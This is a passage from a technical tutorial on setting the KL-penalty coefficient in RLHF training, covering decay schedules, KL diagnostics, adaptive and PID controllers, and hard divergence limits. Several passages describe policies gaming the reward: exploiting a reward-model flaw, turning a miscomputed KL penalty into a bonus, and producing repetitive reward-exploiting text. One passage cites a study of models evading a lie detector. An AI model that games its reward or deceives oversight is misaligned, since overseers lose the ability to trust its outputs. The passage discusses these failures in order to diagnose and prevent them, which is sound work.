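*ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains models to turn questions into database queries, compares a decaying KL penalty with no penalty. One run of a small Gemma 4 model used β = 0.005 for the first 40 steps, 0.001 for the next 40 and zero afterwards, while another used β = 0 throughout. The run with the penalty had about 2% better accuracy and kept learning past step 100, while the other lost most of the variety in its outputs within 40 steps and stalled. A third run with β held at 0.005 would have shown whether the decay helped or whether any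 small early penalty would have done as well.

*Dropout-GRPO* (2026) reduces β in proportion to the learning rate. With β fixed, the policy eventually settles where the pull toward the reference model cancels the push from the reward. Lowering the learning rate weakens both equally, so that point stays the same. Lowering β as well changes the objective during the run and moves the point farther from the reference model, so the policy can keep drifting. The same held-out evaluation can show whether the extra divergence is worth having.

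*KDRL* (2025) also reports that a linear decay beat several constant values, but its KL term measures distance from a stronger teacher model. The reason to stop imitating a teacher late in training doesn't apply to a penalty that keeps the policy close to the starting model. A constant β is the better default because there is little evidence for decaying an ordinary KL penalty, and a schedule requires tuning its start, end and shape.

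### Reading the KL curve

A useful log includes the KL divergence from the reference model, the KL between consecutive policies, the reward model's score, the total penalty and the average response length. TRL records the first four separately. The first check comes before any update. The policy and the reference model are still identical at that point, so the log ratio should be zero at every token, apart from rounding. If it isn't, the code may have loaded the wrong checkpoint or left dropout on. Dropout randomly disables parts of the network, so the same token gets a different probability on each pass, which is why Huang and colleagues turn it off.

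**Steady growth** in KL is normal in a working run. KL may still be rising at the end, which is a problem only if held-out quality has stopped rising with it. The solution then is to return to the best checkpoint or rerun with a larger β. The *Training FAQ* recommends keeping KL between 0 and 10, but its example settings limit responses to 32 tokens, so this range doesn't transfer to long responses. If KL stays near zero and the score is also flat, β is probably too large or the learning rate too small.

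**If KL rises too fast from the start**, one possible cause is a missing temperature adjustment. Samplers often divide the logits by a temperature below 1 to make likely tokens even more likely. If two tokens have logits of 1 and 0, a model sampling at a temperature of 0.7 picks the first 81% of the time, but code that omits the temperature records its probability as 73%. Training then adjusts and penalizes a distribution that the model isn't sampling from. The OpenAI code divides the logits by the sampling temperature before computing log-probabilities. When Hugging Face left this step out in an informal test, KL rose faster than expected and performance deteriorated.

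The fix is to apply the same temperature to the policy and reference logits, or to sample at a temperature of 1. PPO's probability ratio may not reveal the mistake, because the same error can appear in both the numerator and the denominator. A better test is to compare the sampler's log-probabilities with the ones the training code recomputes, after confirming that the sampler reports them with the temperature applied.

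A sudden jump in KL usually means that an update was too large. The *PPO Trainer* documentation says that the ratio between the new and old probabilities should stay around 1.0, and that averages such as 2.0 or 0.1 are a sign of overly drastic updates. The Hugging Face reproduction traced one case to Adam, the algorithm that turns gradients into weight changes. Adam divides each step by a running estimate of the gradient's size plus a small constant, ε. PyTorch and TensorFlow correct this estimate differently, which makes ε effectively smaller in PyTorch early in training. With the usual settings, it is about 32 times smaller at the first step and 3 times smaller at step 100, so weights with very small gradients move much further than in TensorFlow.

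When the team fed both versions the same early data, PyTorch's Adam produced an approximate KL between policies of 0.0024, compared with 0.00037 for the original TensorFlow code, and clipping occurred 4.4 times as often. The smallest GPT-2 model performed about the same either way, but the larger GPT-2 XL's divergence from the reference spiked sharply. One seed on the sentiment task reached 17.5 nats, although the controller's target was 6. A custom Adam that follows TensorFlow's formula made the early updates consistent with the original's.

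The general remedy for a KL spike is to restart from a checkpoint before the jump with a lower learning rate, a gradual warm-up or fewer passes over each batch. Raising β is a weak remedy because the penalty responds only after the policy has moved. Lambert notes that a very large KL usually means a bug or a broken model. The samples and the score help identify the cause. If the score jumps along with KL and the text turns strange, the policy is probably exploiting a flaw in the reward model. In that case, the reward model needs repair or the penalty needs to be stronger.

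**A negative estimate.** A single batch can give a slightly negative estimate by chance, especially early on, but an estimate that stays negative means the responses don't come from the distribution whose probabilities the code is using. If the sampler actually draws from some other distribution q, the average log ratio is

KL(q ‖ π_ref) − KL(q ‖ π)

This is negative whenever q is closer to the reference model than to the policy. The *Training FAQ* names two settings that can cause it: top-k sampling, which allows only the k most likely tokens, and a minimum length, which blocks the token that ends a response.

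The policy can exploit this error, because a negative KL turns the penalty into a bonus. Suppose the sampler blocks the end token for the first ten positions. The reference model gives that token a probability of 0.1, and the policy learns to give it 0.9 while keeping the other tokens in the same proportions. The text doesn't change, since the sampler discards the end token. But the policy now gives each of the ten sampled tokens one-ninth the probability that the reference does, for a log ratio of −2.2 per token. At β = 0.1, the ten tokens together add 2.2 to the reward, which is more than two standard deviations if the reward is normalized.

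Sampling from the full distribution, with top-k and top-p filtering off and no minimum length, fixes this problem. Logging the plain log ratio is also useful, even if training uses the k3 estimator, because k3 can't go below zero. In this example, k3 would be +5.8 nats per token, which looks like ordinary drift.

**A penalty larger than the gain in score.** It is useful to compare the penalty, β times the KL, with the rise in score since the start of training. If scores are normally distributed, the penalty at the optimum is half the gain. If the penalty exceeds the gain, the policy has a lower penalized reward than the reference model it started from, which can't be optimal for any β. The likely causes are an update that is too large or a penalty in the wrong units, such as a coefficient meant for the per-token average applied to the sum. The remedy is to fix the units or lower the learning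 rate, and to reduce β only if the score still can't rise.

TRL's penalty sums the log ratio over tokens, so KL can rise because responses get longer, even when KL per token stays the same. At 0.02 nats per token, going from 200 to 500 tokens raises the total from 4 nats to 10. Plotting KL per token beside response length shows whether this is happening. If the extra length is useful, as it may be for reasoning, the developer can judge the run by KL per token and use a penalty that doesn't grow with length. If the extra length is padding, the developer needs to correct the length itself. Huang and colleagues gave a fixed score of −1 to any summary that failed to end within the token limit, which encourages shorter summaries. This only works if finished summaries usually score above −1, so the developer has to choose the fixed score after normalizing the reward.

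## Running a controller that aims at a target divergence

Ziegler and colleagues began adjusting β during training so that runs with different random seeds would end at similar divergences and could be compared fairly. If policy A scores higher than policy B at a different divergence, it may have a better reward model, or it may have drifted further from the reference policy. Matching the divergences rules out the second explanation. One experiment compared training on a known sentiment score with training on reward models learned from limited numbers of simulated human judgments. They ran five seeds and used a target of 8 nats for every run.

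### The update rule and its speed

After each batch, the code averages the KL divergence from the reference policy over the responses and computes a relative error:

e = clip((KL − target)/target, −0.2, 0.2)

It then changes the coefficient:

β ← β × (1 + 0.1 e)

The 0.1 is the gain, which multiplies the error to give the fractional change in β per batch. With a target of 6 nats, a measured KL of 6.6 gives an error of 0.1 and raises β by 1%. The error reaches its limit of 0.2 at 7.2 nats, so β rises by 2% per batch at that KL or any higher one. Below 4.8 nats, β falls by 2% per batch.

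The code that Hugging Face reproduced from OpenAI's repository replaces the gain with two numbers:

β ← β × (1 + e × n_steps/horizon)

The reproduction starts β at 0.15 and uses a target of 6 and a horizon of 10,000 for both style tasks, although the paper gives 10 as the sentiment target. With the paper's batch size of 1,024 as n_steps, the gain is 1,024/10,000 = 0.1024, which agrees with the paper's 0.1, so n_steps is the number of responses in a batch, not tokens or optimizer steps. Hugging Face's text describes the KL as the divergence between the current and previous policies, but the paper's controller uses the divergence from the reference policy.

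Because n_steps counts responses, changing the batch size changes the speed of the controller. These figures are for a horizon of 10,000:

| n_steps | Gain | Largest change in β per update | Updates needed to double β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.1024 | 2% | 35 |
| 512 | 0.0512 | 1% | 68 |
| 64 | 0.0064 | 0.13% | 540 |
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.002% | 35,000 |

In every row, β needs about 35,000 responses to double. The original runs of 2 million responses were long enough for β to double more than 50 times. A run of 50,000 responses is long enough for only one doubling, so a controller copied with its default horizon behaves almost like a fixed coefficient. With batches of 64, a horizon of 640 would restore the original gain of 0.1.

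The last row shows the result of passing n_steps = 1 at each optimizer step. OpenDILab's *lightrft.trainer.kl_controller*, from a current training library, keeps the original interface, in which the caller supplies both the KL value and n_steps. PyTorch's TorchRL controller takes a list of KL values but no separate count. If the code uses the length of that list as n_steps, passing a single batch average produces the 35,000-update version. In any library, you can find the true gain by comparing two successive values of β in the log.

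### Why the divergence overshoots

At the start of training, the policy and reference policy are identical, so KL is zero and the error is −0.2. With a gain of 0.1024, β falls from 0.15 to 0.053 in 50 updates, which weakens the penalty while the policy has barely moved.

Ziegler and colleagues call their rule a "log-space proportional controller". A proportional controller sets its output from the current error. Here the current error sets only the change in β. Taking logs and using the fact that each change is small gives

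log β_t ≈ log β_0 + K × (e_0 + e_1 + … + e_(t−1))

where K is the gain. The coefficient therefore depends on the sum of all past errors, which engineers call integral control. An advantage of this is that β stops changing only when the error is zero, so a run that settles does so at the target. A purely proportional rule would usually settle some distance away. The disadvantage is that β is at its lowest when KL first climbs to the target, because every error up to then has been negative. KL keeps rising until enough positive errors have built β back up.

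A small model shows how large the overshoot can be. Suppose scores are normally distributed with σ = 1, and training adjusts one number, λ, that sets how strongly the policy favors high scores. The policy is then the optimum for a coefficient of 1/λ, and its divergence is λ²/2. Gradient ascent on the penalized reward raises λ at a rate proportional to 1 − βλ, so the policy stops moving when λ = 1/β. Let the learning rate be such that an unpenalized policy reaches 6 nats in 100 updates. With a target of 6, for which the correct β is 0.29, the controller gives these approximate results:

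| Initial β | Gain | Lowest β allowed | β when KL first reaches 6 | Peak KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.1 | none | 0.018 | 18 |
| 0.15 | 0.01 | none | 0.12 | 16 |
| 0.29 | 0.1 | none | 0.03 | 15 |
| 0.29 | 0.01 | none | 0.20 | 8 |
| 0.29 | 0.1 | 0.145 | 0.145 | 8 |

In the top row, KL reaches the target after about 110 updates, when β is a sixteenth of the value needed to hold it there. At 2% per update, β takes more than 130 updates to reach that value, and KL peaks at three times the target near update 220. By the time KL falls back to 6, β has risen to 0.76, which is too high, so KL dips to about 3.4 nats before rising again. The score falls with it, from 6 to 2.6 standard deviations above the reference policy's mean.

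With a fixed β of 0.29, KL would approach 6 nats without exceeding it, but choosing that value requires knowing in advance how the reward behaves. The bottom two rows come close to this behavior by keeping β from falling far during KL's initial climb, using either a slow gain or a floor at half the starting value. Holding β constant until KL first comes within 20% of the target would have a similar effect.

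Real policies have many more parameters than this model, and their learning rates usually change. In the OpenAI code, the learning rate declines to zero, so the policy hardly changes near the end of a run, while β keeps changing as long as the divergence is off target. The last β in the log may therefore be far from the coefficient that would keep the divergence at its final value.

### The doubling rule in PPO

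Schulman and colleagues published a more abrupt controller two years earlier. After each policy update, it halves β if the measured KL is below the target divided by 1.5, and doubles β if the KL is above 1.5 times the target. Otherwise it leaves β unchanged. They report that updates with a KL far from the target are rare, that the algorithm isn't very sensitive to the numbers 1.5 and 2, and that the initial β matters little because the algorithm quickly adjusts it.

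A rule this fast works because it measures the KL of a single update. That distance starts from zero with each batch, so a change in β affects the whole of the next measurement. Distance from the reference policy builds up over many updates, so it responds slowly to changes in β. In the model above, the doubling rule would halve β at nearly every update for the first hundred or so, and after ten updates β would be about a thousandth of its starting value.

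The PPO paper also directly compares fixed and adaptive penalties, which few other sources do. The researchers ran each setting with three seeds on each of the seven robotics tasks mentioned earlier, scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1, and averaged the 21 runs.

| Method | Settings | Average scores |
|---|---|---|
| Clipping | ε = 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.76, 0.82, 0.70 |
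| Adaptive penalty | target = 0.003, 0.01, 0.03 | 0.68, 0.74, 0.71 |
| Fixed penalty | β = 0.3, 1, 3, 10 | 0.62, 0.71, 0.72, 0.69 |
| No clipping or penalty | | −0.39 |

The best adaptive setting scored only 0.02 higher than the best fixed one, a β of 3 used for all seven tasks, and 21 runs per setting may not be enough to establish that difference. The gap was small even though Schulman and colleagues had justified adapting β on the grounds that one value rarely suits different problems, or even different stages of the same problem. The target was also no easier to choose than β. Scores ranged from 0.68 to 0.74 over a tenfold range of targets, and from 0.69 to 0.72 as β went from 1 to 10.

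Clipping did better than both fixed and adaptive KL penalties. *KLip-PPO* (2026) points to a possible reason. A penalty applies the same β to every sample in the batch, even if a controller adjusts β between updates, while clipping acts on each sample according to how far its probability has moved.

None of these scores measures how well a method controls the distance from a reference policy, so they provide little direct evidence about RLHF. The doubling rule is still used to limit updates. *Beyond Importance Sampling* (2026) applies it with a target of 0.02 and keeps β between 0.01 and 5, a range of about nine doublings.

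### PID controllers

Some recent projects add terms to the 2019 rule. A proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller combines the current error, the accumulated error and the latest change in the error. Lambert traces the use of full PID control on a penalty coefficient to work on constrained reinforcement learning by Stooke and colleagues in 2020. *Pixelis* uses this version:

β ← β × [1 + 0.30 e + 0.05 I + 0.10 (e − e_previous)]

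The term I is the running sum of errors, and the code keeps β between 0.001 and 100. The code divides the error by the target, as Ziegler and colleagues do, but doesn't clip the result to ±0.2. A KL of twice the target therefore gives an error of 1 and raises β by at least 30% in one update, unless the running sum is still negative.

The names of the three terms are misleading here too, because the bracket multiplies the previous β and each term therefore controls a change in log β. Over successive updates, the "proportional" term accumulates into integral control, and the "integral" term becomes a sum of sums. The changes in error add up to the current error minus the first one, so the "derivative" term makes β respond to the current error. It also dampens oscillation. A developer who sees KL swinging above and below the target can try raising the derivative gain or lowering the other two.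 Raising the integral gain would probably make the swings larger.

The accumulated error needs a limit. If KL stays at zero for 100 updates, an unlimited sum reaches −100, and the controller would keep lowering β long after KL had passed the target, a problem called windup. *Pixelis* caps the sum at ±5. If KL then rises to 0.20 nats per token, above the target of 0.15, while the sum is still −5, the error is 0.33 and β begins to rise after about nine updates at that level. Even with the cap, when KL is near zero, these gains lower β from 0.1 to the floor of 0.001 in about seven updates. β can then rise again much faster than under the 2019 rule because the error is not clipped.

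According to the project's supplement, the controller uses a smoothed KL, an exponential moving average with a weight of 0.9 on past values. The derivative term stays off for the first 100 steps so that initial jumps in KL don't disturb β. The developers chose gains that, in their own checks, brought KL to its target in under 200 steps with less than 10% overshoot. They found the same gains adequate for both training phases that used them, with an 8-billion-parameter model. For other model sizes, they recommend tuning the proportional gain first, then the derivative gain, then the integral gain. They also say that PID control settles faster and overshoots less than a proportional rule, but they give figures only for the PID version.

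One of those phases adapts the model at test time, with a median KL of about 0.16 and a 95th percentile of about 0.19. These numbers don't by themselves show close control, because the reference in this phase is a moving average of the policy itself, updated each time by shifting it 1% of the way toward the current policy. The KL therefore stays small if the policy moves slowly, even if it has moved far from the original model.

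*PowerGenie* (2026), which trains a model to design power converter circuits, uses a simpler rule with a frozen fine-tuned model as the reference:

β ← β × exp(α × (KL − target))

This rule is also integral control of log β, with upper and lower bounds on β. The error is in nats and isn't clipped, so the effect of a given α depends on the target and the units. With α = 0.1 and a target of 6 nats, a KL of 17.5 nats would multiply β by about 3.2 in one update, whereas the 2019 rule would raise it by 2%.

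### Coefficients that respond to other signals

Two other recent projects adjust the coefficient without aiming at a KL value. *fg-expo* (2026) sets β from the policy's accuracy on the current batch. It lowers β when most answers are wrong, on the grounds that the reference policy is a poor guide and the model needs room to explore, and raises β when most are right, to preserve what the model can already do. Upper and lower limits on the scaling function keep β within the same order of magnitude throughout training.

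The direction agrees with Dymetman's calculation for 0/1 rewards, in which a base model that succeeds more often needs a larger β to reach the same final success rate. However, *fg-expo* uses the success rate of the policy being trained, which rises during a successful run. Because β depends only on the current batch, it can't accumulate old errors and overshoot as described above. But the rule doesn't measure KL, so the final divergence can still differ between seeds.

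*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) trains a student model on the difference between a teacher's log-probabilities after and before the teacher's own reinforcement learning. This difference equals the teacher's original reward divided by the β used in its training, plus a constant for each prompt. Nobody can recover this β from the two saved models, so the reward's scale is unknown, and a KL coefficient that works for one teacher and student may be far too strong or too weak for another pair. The method therefore adjusts the student's coefficient according to the sign of the average training signal. This addresses the unknown scale, but a user who needs a particular divergence would still have to check it separately.

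### Does a controller improve the result?

The clearest benefit is a fair comparison between runs, which is what Ziegler and colleagues wanted. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues used a PID controller for this reason in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026). They tested whether using a lie detector to decide which responses get expensive human review leads to more honest models. At the detector's most sensitive setting, undetected deception fell from 34% for a model with 1 billion parameters to 14% for one with 405 billion.

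The deception rate also depends on how far training moves the policy, and a fixed β produces different divergences at different model sizes. If KL had not been controlled, the trend across model sizes could have reflected these differences in divergence as much as size itself. Every model therefore had a target KL of 0.15, and the controller adjusted the coefficient to meet it.

A controller can also limit the damage when a reward model behaves unexpectedly. In the earlier example of a reward model with a rare flaw, a developer who aimed at 8 nats by fixing β at 0.25 would get an optimal policy that exploits the flaw in 98% of its responses. A controller that held the optimal policy at 8 nats would settle at a β of about 0.34, and about 28% of responses would exploit the flaw. The KL curve would look normal despite these bad responses.

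Evidence that a controller produces better models than a well-chosen fixed β is much harder to find. *Pixelis* reports that removing its KL control pushed token-level KL above 0.40 and caused accuracy to collapse. This supports having some penalty, but a fixed β tuned to reach the same KL might have done equally well.

In one experiment, however, the reward began to drop in the middle of a PPO run that used the controller. Zhu, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment*, proposed an alternative to PPO called APA and compared it with PPO using the controller from Ziegler and colleagues, on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless responses. In one ablation with a 125-million-parameter model, they ran PPO with the controller, starting from β = 0.05, and again with no KL control. Without KL control, PPO reached a higher reward than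 APA, but with a much larger divergence. With the controller, the reward rose before it dropped. Zhu and colleagues explain that the policy had moved so far from its starting point that the KL penalty came to dominate the reward.

The small model above goes through a similar sequence. KL overshoots, the penalty grows larger than the gain in score, and training then pulls the policy back, which lowers its score. In the ablation, though, β may have changed very little. The training code generated 64 responses per round and made two passes over them in batches of 8, for 16 optimizer steps per round. If the horizon was the common 10,000, β needed about 540 rounds to double. Per optimizer step, it could change only about 1/64 as fast as in the original experiments, which took four steps per batch of 1,024 responses. In that case, the penalty grew mostly because KL grew, and the controller was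 too slow to prevent it.

The ablation used one seed and had no run with a fixed β. A fixed coefficient of 0.05 could have caused the same decline if large updates had carried the policy past its optimum. Zhu and colleagues also saw instability in PPO without the controller, and PPO became more stable as models grew. With a 6-billion-parameter model, PPO controlled KL slightly better than APA did. The result is a good reason to watch for this failure, though it gives only weak grounds for rejecting controllers in general.

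### Choosing the target, the starting β and the gain

The best target is the KL at which held-out quality peaks in a sweep over fixed coefficients. In the previous section's hypothetical sweep, that would be about 7 nats, the final KL of the run with β = 0.1. The same sweep also gives a good fixed β, so the controller is worth adding mainly if runs with different seeds end at very different KLs or if later experiments will use other reward models or model sizes.

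Without a sweep, one can take the target from an earlier run on a similar task. Hollinsworth and colleagues chose 0.15 to overlap with the divergences in a previous study that held β fixed. This makes their results comparable with that study's but doesn't show that 0.15 is the best value. Targets also need converting when response length changes, as the earlier *Pixelis* and Ziegler numbers show.

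The starting β can come from the formula for normal scores used to choose a sweep's starting value, with the target as the divergence. If a previous controlled run exists, the median β from its second half is a better guess. Starting too high wastes some training time while β comes down, and starting too low adds to the overshoot because β is already too small before the controller begins to lower it further.

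Limits on β deserve as much attention as the gain. The range in *Pixelis* spans a factor of 100,000, so it catches only extreme failures. A floor at half the starting value prevented most of the overshoot in the model above. If β stays at the floor for a long time with KL below the target, the floor is too high or the target is unreachable. The developer can then lower the floor gradually, checking at each step whether the extra divergence improves quality.

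The gain determines how long β takes to double, and that time should be compared with the number of updates the policy needs to reach the target. If the policy gets there in 100 updates, a gain of 0.01 doubles β in about 340 updates, which is suitable when the starting β is probably close. If the starting β could be wrong by a factor of five, that gain would need about 800 updates to correct it, so a gain of 0.1 with a floor is safer. In the standard code, the horizon is n_steps divided by the gain, so a gain of 0.01 with 512 responses per batch requires a horizon of 51,200.

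Noise in the measured KL is usually a minor concern. For an optimal policy with normally distributed scores, the log ratio has a standard deviation of √(2 × KL) across responses to the same prompt, or about 3.5 nats when KL is at a target of 6 nats. The standard error is then 0.11 nats for an average over 1,024 responses and 0.43 nats, about 7% of the target, for an average over 64. The 2019 rule changes β slowly enough for errors of that size to cancel out.

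### How controllers fail

The target may be higher than the task requires. With a 0/1 reward and a reference policy that succeeds 25% of the time, a policy can reach perfect accuracy with 1.4 nats of divergence. If the target is 6 nats, the error stays negative and β falls toward zero. The policy then either stays below the target for the whole run or spends the remaining 4.6 nats on changes that don't improve accuracy. Averages over prompts can hide this, because hard prompts need more divergence than easy ones. A β that keeps falling after accuracy has leveled off is a sign that the target is too high.

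A controller also reacts to changes in KL that are unrelated to how well the policy performs. In the earlier example, longer responses alone raise total KL from 4 to 10 nats. A controller with a target of 6 nats per response will first lower β and then raise it, and the stronger penalty discourages longer responses, which is harmful if the task needs longer reasoning. A per-token target avoids this problem but allows total divergence to grow with length.

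Replacing the reference policy during training, as the DeepSeek-R1 developers did, causes the opposite error. The measured KL drops to zero at each replacement, so the controller weakens the penalty, however far the policy has moved from the original model. A developer who combines replacement with a controller should hold β constant for a while after each replacement and log the distance from the original model separately.

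The standard rule responds too slowly to sudden jumps in divergence. In the Hugging Face run that reached 17.5 nats with a target of 6, β could rise by only 2% per update, the same rate as it would at 7.2 nats. A controller with a much higher gain would react sooner, but it could hold the policy near the reference long after the jump had passed. It is better to find the cause, which in that case was the optimizer, and restart from an earlier checkpoint.

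These failures are easier to recognize when β, KL and their product appear on the same plot. In a healthy run, β levels off while KL stays near the target. If β and KL oscillate, with β peaking after KL, the gain is too high for a policy that responds so slowly. If β is still moving steadily in one direction at the end, the controller never reached its target or adjusted β too slowly to have much effect. When β levels off, the run is worth repeating with β fixed at that value. If the fixed run ends at a similar KL and quality over several seeds, later runs on the same task can do without the controller.

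## Imposing a hard limit on divergence

A KL controller steers the policy to a chosen divergence, even if the task needs less. A developer who only wants to prevent excessive drift can set a hard limit instead. The two approaches are similar in practice, because most implementations of a hard limit adjust a penalty.

### The constrained problem

The aim is to find the policy that maximizes

E r(x,y) subject to KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≤ ε

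The usual approach attaches a multiplier β ≥ 0 to the limit, which gives the Lagrangian

L(π, β) = E r(x,y) − β [KL(π ‖ π_ref) − ε]

For any given β, the term βε is constant, so the policy that maximizes L is the same π* that maximizes the penalized reward. But ε now determines β. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) analyzes a version whose limit grows in proportion to response length. The solution is again π*, with the multiplier chosen so that the divergence equals the limit. The paper's β multiplies the reward, so it corresponds to 1/β here.

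At the solution, β × (KL − ε) = 0, a condition called complementary slackness. If β is positive, the policy is at the limit, and β is the extra reward per additional nat of divergence. If the policy stays below the limit, more divergence would not increase the reward, and β is zero.

A penalty and a limit have the same solution when the limit equals the divergence that the penalty produces. Suppose the best policy under a fixed β has a divergence of 6 nats. The penalty for any other policy within 6 nats is no larger, so if that policy had a higher reward, it would also have a higher penalized reward, and the first policy would not be the best. With normally distributed scores and σ = 1, a limit of 6 nats corresponds to β = 0.29.

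The equivalence between a limit and a penalty fails when the limit exceeds the divergence needed to maximize the reward. In the earlier example of a 0/1 reward with p = 0.25, perfect accuracy requires only 1.39 nats. A limit of 6 nats makes β zero, so nothing favors the 1.39-nat policy over other perfectly accurate policies within the limit, whereas a small penalty would favor it. The equivalence also holds only for optimal policies, so a real run with a limit and one with the matching β can produce different policies.

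### Finding the multiplier by dual ascent

Let g(β) be the highest value of L that any policy reaches at a given β. The correct multiplier minimizes g, whose slope is ε minus the divergence of the best policy at that β. Stepping against the slope gives

β ← max(0, β + η(KL − ε))

where η is the step size. This rule usually goes by the name dual ascent, although for a maximization problem like this one the steps descend g. The following run uses normally distributed scores with σ = 1, a limit of 6 nats and η = 0.01. It assumes that the policy reaches its optimum before each update of β.

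| Update | β | KL (nats) | KL − ε | New β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 12.50 | 6.50 | 0.265 |
| 2 | 0.265 | 7.12 | 1.12 | 0.276 |
| 3 | 0.276 | 6.55 | 0.55 | 0.282 |
| 4 | 0.282 | 6.30 | 0.30 | 0.285 |

β is heading for 0.289, and each update removes a little over 40% of the remaining error. With η = 0.05, the first update would raise β to 0.525, and the run would end up alternating between about 7.5 and 4.5 nats, so every second policy would break the limit.

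With the 0/1 reward and β starting at 0.3, the divergence is about 1 nat, or 5 nats below the limit. At η = 0.01, β falls by about 0.05 per update and reaches zero on the seventh.

A target-KL controller, such as the rule from Ziegler and colleagues, settles at the same point, because it also lowers β toward zero when the KL is below its target. A limit of 6 nats therefore doesn't hold a policy at 4 nats.

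A developer who doesn't want the policy to diverge further for tiny gains in reward can replace the 0 in the update with a floor, such as 0.05. Training then solves the ordinary penalized problem at β = 0.05 and uses a stronger penalty only when needed to keep divergence within the limit.

The two rules differ in that the controller multiplies β, while dual ascent adds to it. If β has fallen to 0.001, a controller that changes it by at most 2% per update needs about 230 updates to bring it back to 0.1. Dual ascent with η = 0.01 needs about 10 updates if the policy stays 1 nat over the limit. But η has to scale with the rewards, because multiplying every reward by ten multiplies the correct β by ten.

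### Overshoot and guarantees

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, studied dual ascent on simulated robots that must reach goals while limiting their contact with hazards. The multiplier applied to hazard contact instead of KL divergence, but the update has the same form. They point out that this update is integral control, like the target-KL rule. In most of the environments, hazard contact oscillated or overshot the limit and settled slowly.

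A larger step size made these oscillations smaller and eventually removed them, the opposite of what happens in the example above. In the example, the policy adjusts fully between updates, so it oscillates only if the step size is too large. A real policy adjusts more slowly, and if the multiplier also changes slowly, the policy can go far past the limit before the penalty grows large enough to pull it back. But the largest step sizes reduced the robots' reward because the penalty kept swinging between extremes.

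Their PID version sets the multiplier to

β = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂)

Here Δ is the measured cost minus the limit, I is the running sum of Δ, and ∂ is the latest rise in cost, or zero if the cost fell. These terms set the multiplier directly, whereas in *Pixelis* they set its rate of change. The proportional term adds a penalty as soon as the cost passes the limit and removes it when the cost drops back, which damps the oscillation. The derivative term can raise the multiplier while the cost is climbing but still below the limit, and in their tests it removed the overshoot. The code also keeps I from going below zero, which prevents windup during long stretches under the limit.

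Stooke and colleagues also confirmed the sensitivity to reward scale. When rewards were ten times larger, the controller behaved as if all its settings were a tenth as large. Rescaling the cost gradient to match the size of the reward gradient made learning nearly identical across a hundredfold range of reward scales.

None of this guarantees that a run stays within its limit. Some proofs show that dual ascent converges to the best policy that satisfies the constraint, but they assume the multiplier changes more slowly than the policy. Many policies along the way may therefore violate the limit. Stooke and colleagues left a rigorous analysis of their extra terms to future work. The practical benefit may also depend on the task. On simulated control tasks, *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between PID and an ordinary Lagrangian method, even after considerable tuning.

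A correct rule for adjusting β can also fail if the penalty doesn't control the policy well. In *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching*, Dong, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned pretrained robot policies under a KL limit of 0.1. They adjusted β by dual ascent, using a smoothed KL estimate. When β weighted an ordinary penalty in the loss, the divergence drifted well above the limit and success rates fell. When β instead controlled how far each sampling step could depart from the pretrained policy, the divergence followed the limit closely. They attribute the failure to strong signals from the learned critic overriding the penalty. RLHF code that puts its KL term in the loss resembles the version that failed, although these experiments involved no language models.

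### Why the limit is softer than it sounds

A limit of 6 nats usually applies to the average divergence over prompts. Wang, Liu and Blanchet write the constraint this way in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, and a single β can enforce only this average. Suppose scores are normally distributed within each prompt, with a standard deviation of 0.5 on half the prompts and 1.5 on the other half. A β of 0.32 meets the limit, but the divergence is 1.2 nats on the first half and 10.8 on the second. The policy moves furthest on the prompts where the reward model separates responses most sharply, whether or not that separation is correct. Enforcing the limit on every prompt would take a separate multiplier for each.

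*Saute RL* shows that a constraint can lower the average safety cost while making the worst episodes worse. Compared with no constraint, the PID method cut the mean cost from 19.9 to 13.7 on a task where a simulated car drives to a goal, but it raised the 99th percentile from 68 to 83.

Estimating the average KL from samples can also miss rare, large divergences. A policy might be at 4 nats on most prompts and at 200 nats on one prompt in a hundred, for a true average of about 6. A batch of 64 prompts with one response each has a 53% chance of containing none of the bad prompts. The measured KL is then about 4, and dual ascent would weaken the penalty. Logging the highest per-response values along with the mean makes this problem easier to spot. The training prompts may also differ from those the model will receive in use, so staying within the limit during training is weak evidence about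 divergence after deployment.

### Stricter ways to stay within a budget

The most direct method is to stop training when the measured KL reaches the budget, which in some experiments gives much the same result as a penalty. If KL rises by 0.05 nats per update and the code checks it every 20 updates, the run can overshoot by a nat. Saving checkpoints solves this by letting the developer return to the last one within the budget or, better, to the one within it with the highest held-out quality. The choice should leave room for measurement error. With 1,000 held-out responses and normally distributed scores, an estimate near 10 nats has a standard error of about 0.14, so a checkpoint measured at 9.7 nats is about two standard errors below a 10-nat budget.

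Stopping a run at a divergence limit gives up some reward. Without a penalty, some of the changes that bring the policy to 10 nats may not increase reward, so the policy can score well below the best one possible at that divergence. The run also ends before its learning rate has come down. Combining a moderate penalty with a stopping rule avoids much of the divergence that doesn't improve reward.

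A cruder way to limit divergence is to discard whole runs. In *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation*, de Langis, Koo and Kang (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to write in combinations of styles, such as informal and negative. They used an adaptive KL controller, searched initial coefficients between 0.2 and 0.4, and eliminated any run that ended with a KL above 20. In their experience, larger divergences came with repetitive text that exploited the reward. Because the threshold applies to the finished run, it keeps bad models from being selected but doesn't make training more reliable. A team that uses such a filter should report how many runs it dropped, since the average over the remaining runs will look better than a typical run.

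Code can also check the limit before accepting each update. If the proposed update would exceed it, the code halves the step and measures the divergence again, repeating until the update stays within the limit. Stooke and colleagues describe an earlier algorithm, Constrained Policy Optimization, that uses this kind of search to nearly satisfy its constraint at every iteration. The search is slow, and they cite a comparison in which simpler Lagrangian methods did as well or better.

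Logit mixing, which Liu and colleagues use to imitate other values of β, can reduce a finished model's divergence. If the model is at the optimum and scores are normally distributed, a mixing weight λ multiplies the KL by λ², so going from 9 nats to 6 takes a λ of about 0.82. The developer still has to measure the resulting divergence and run both the finished model and the reference model at deployment.

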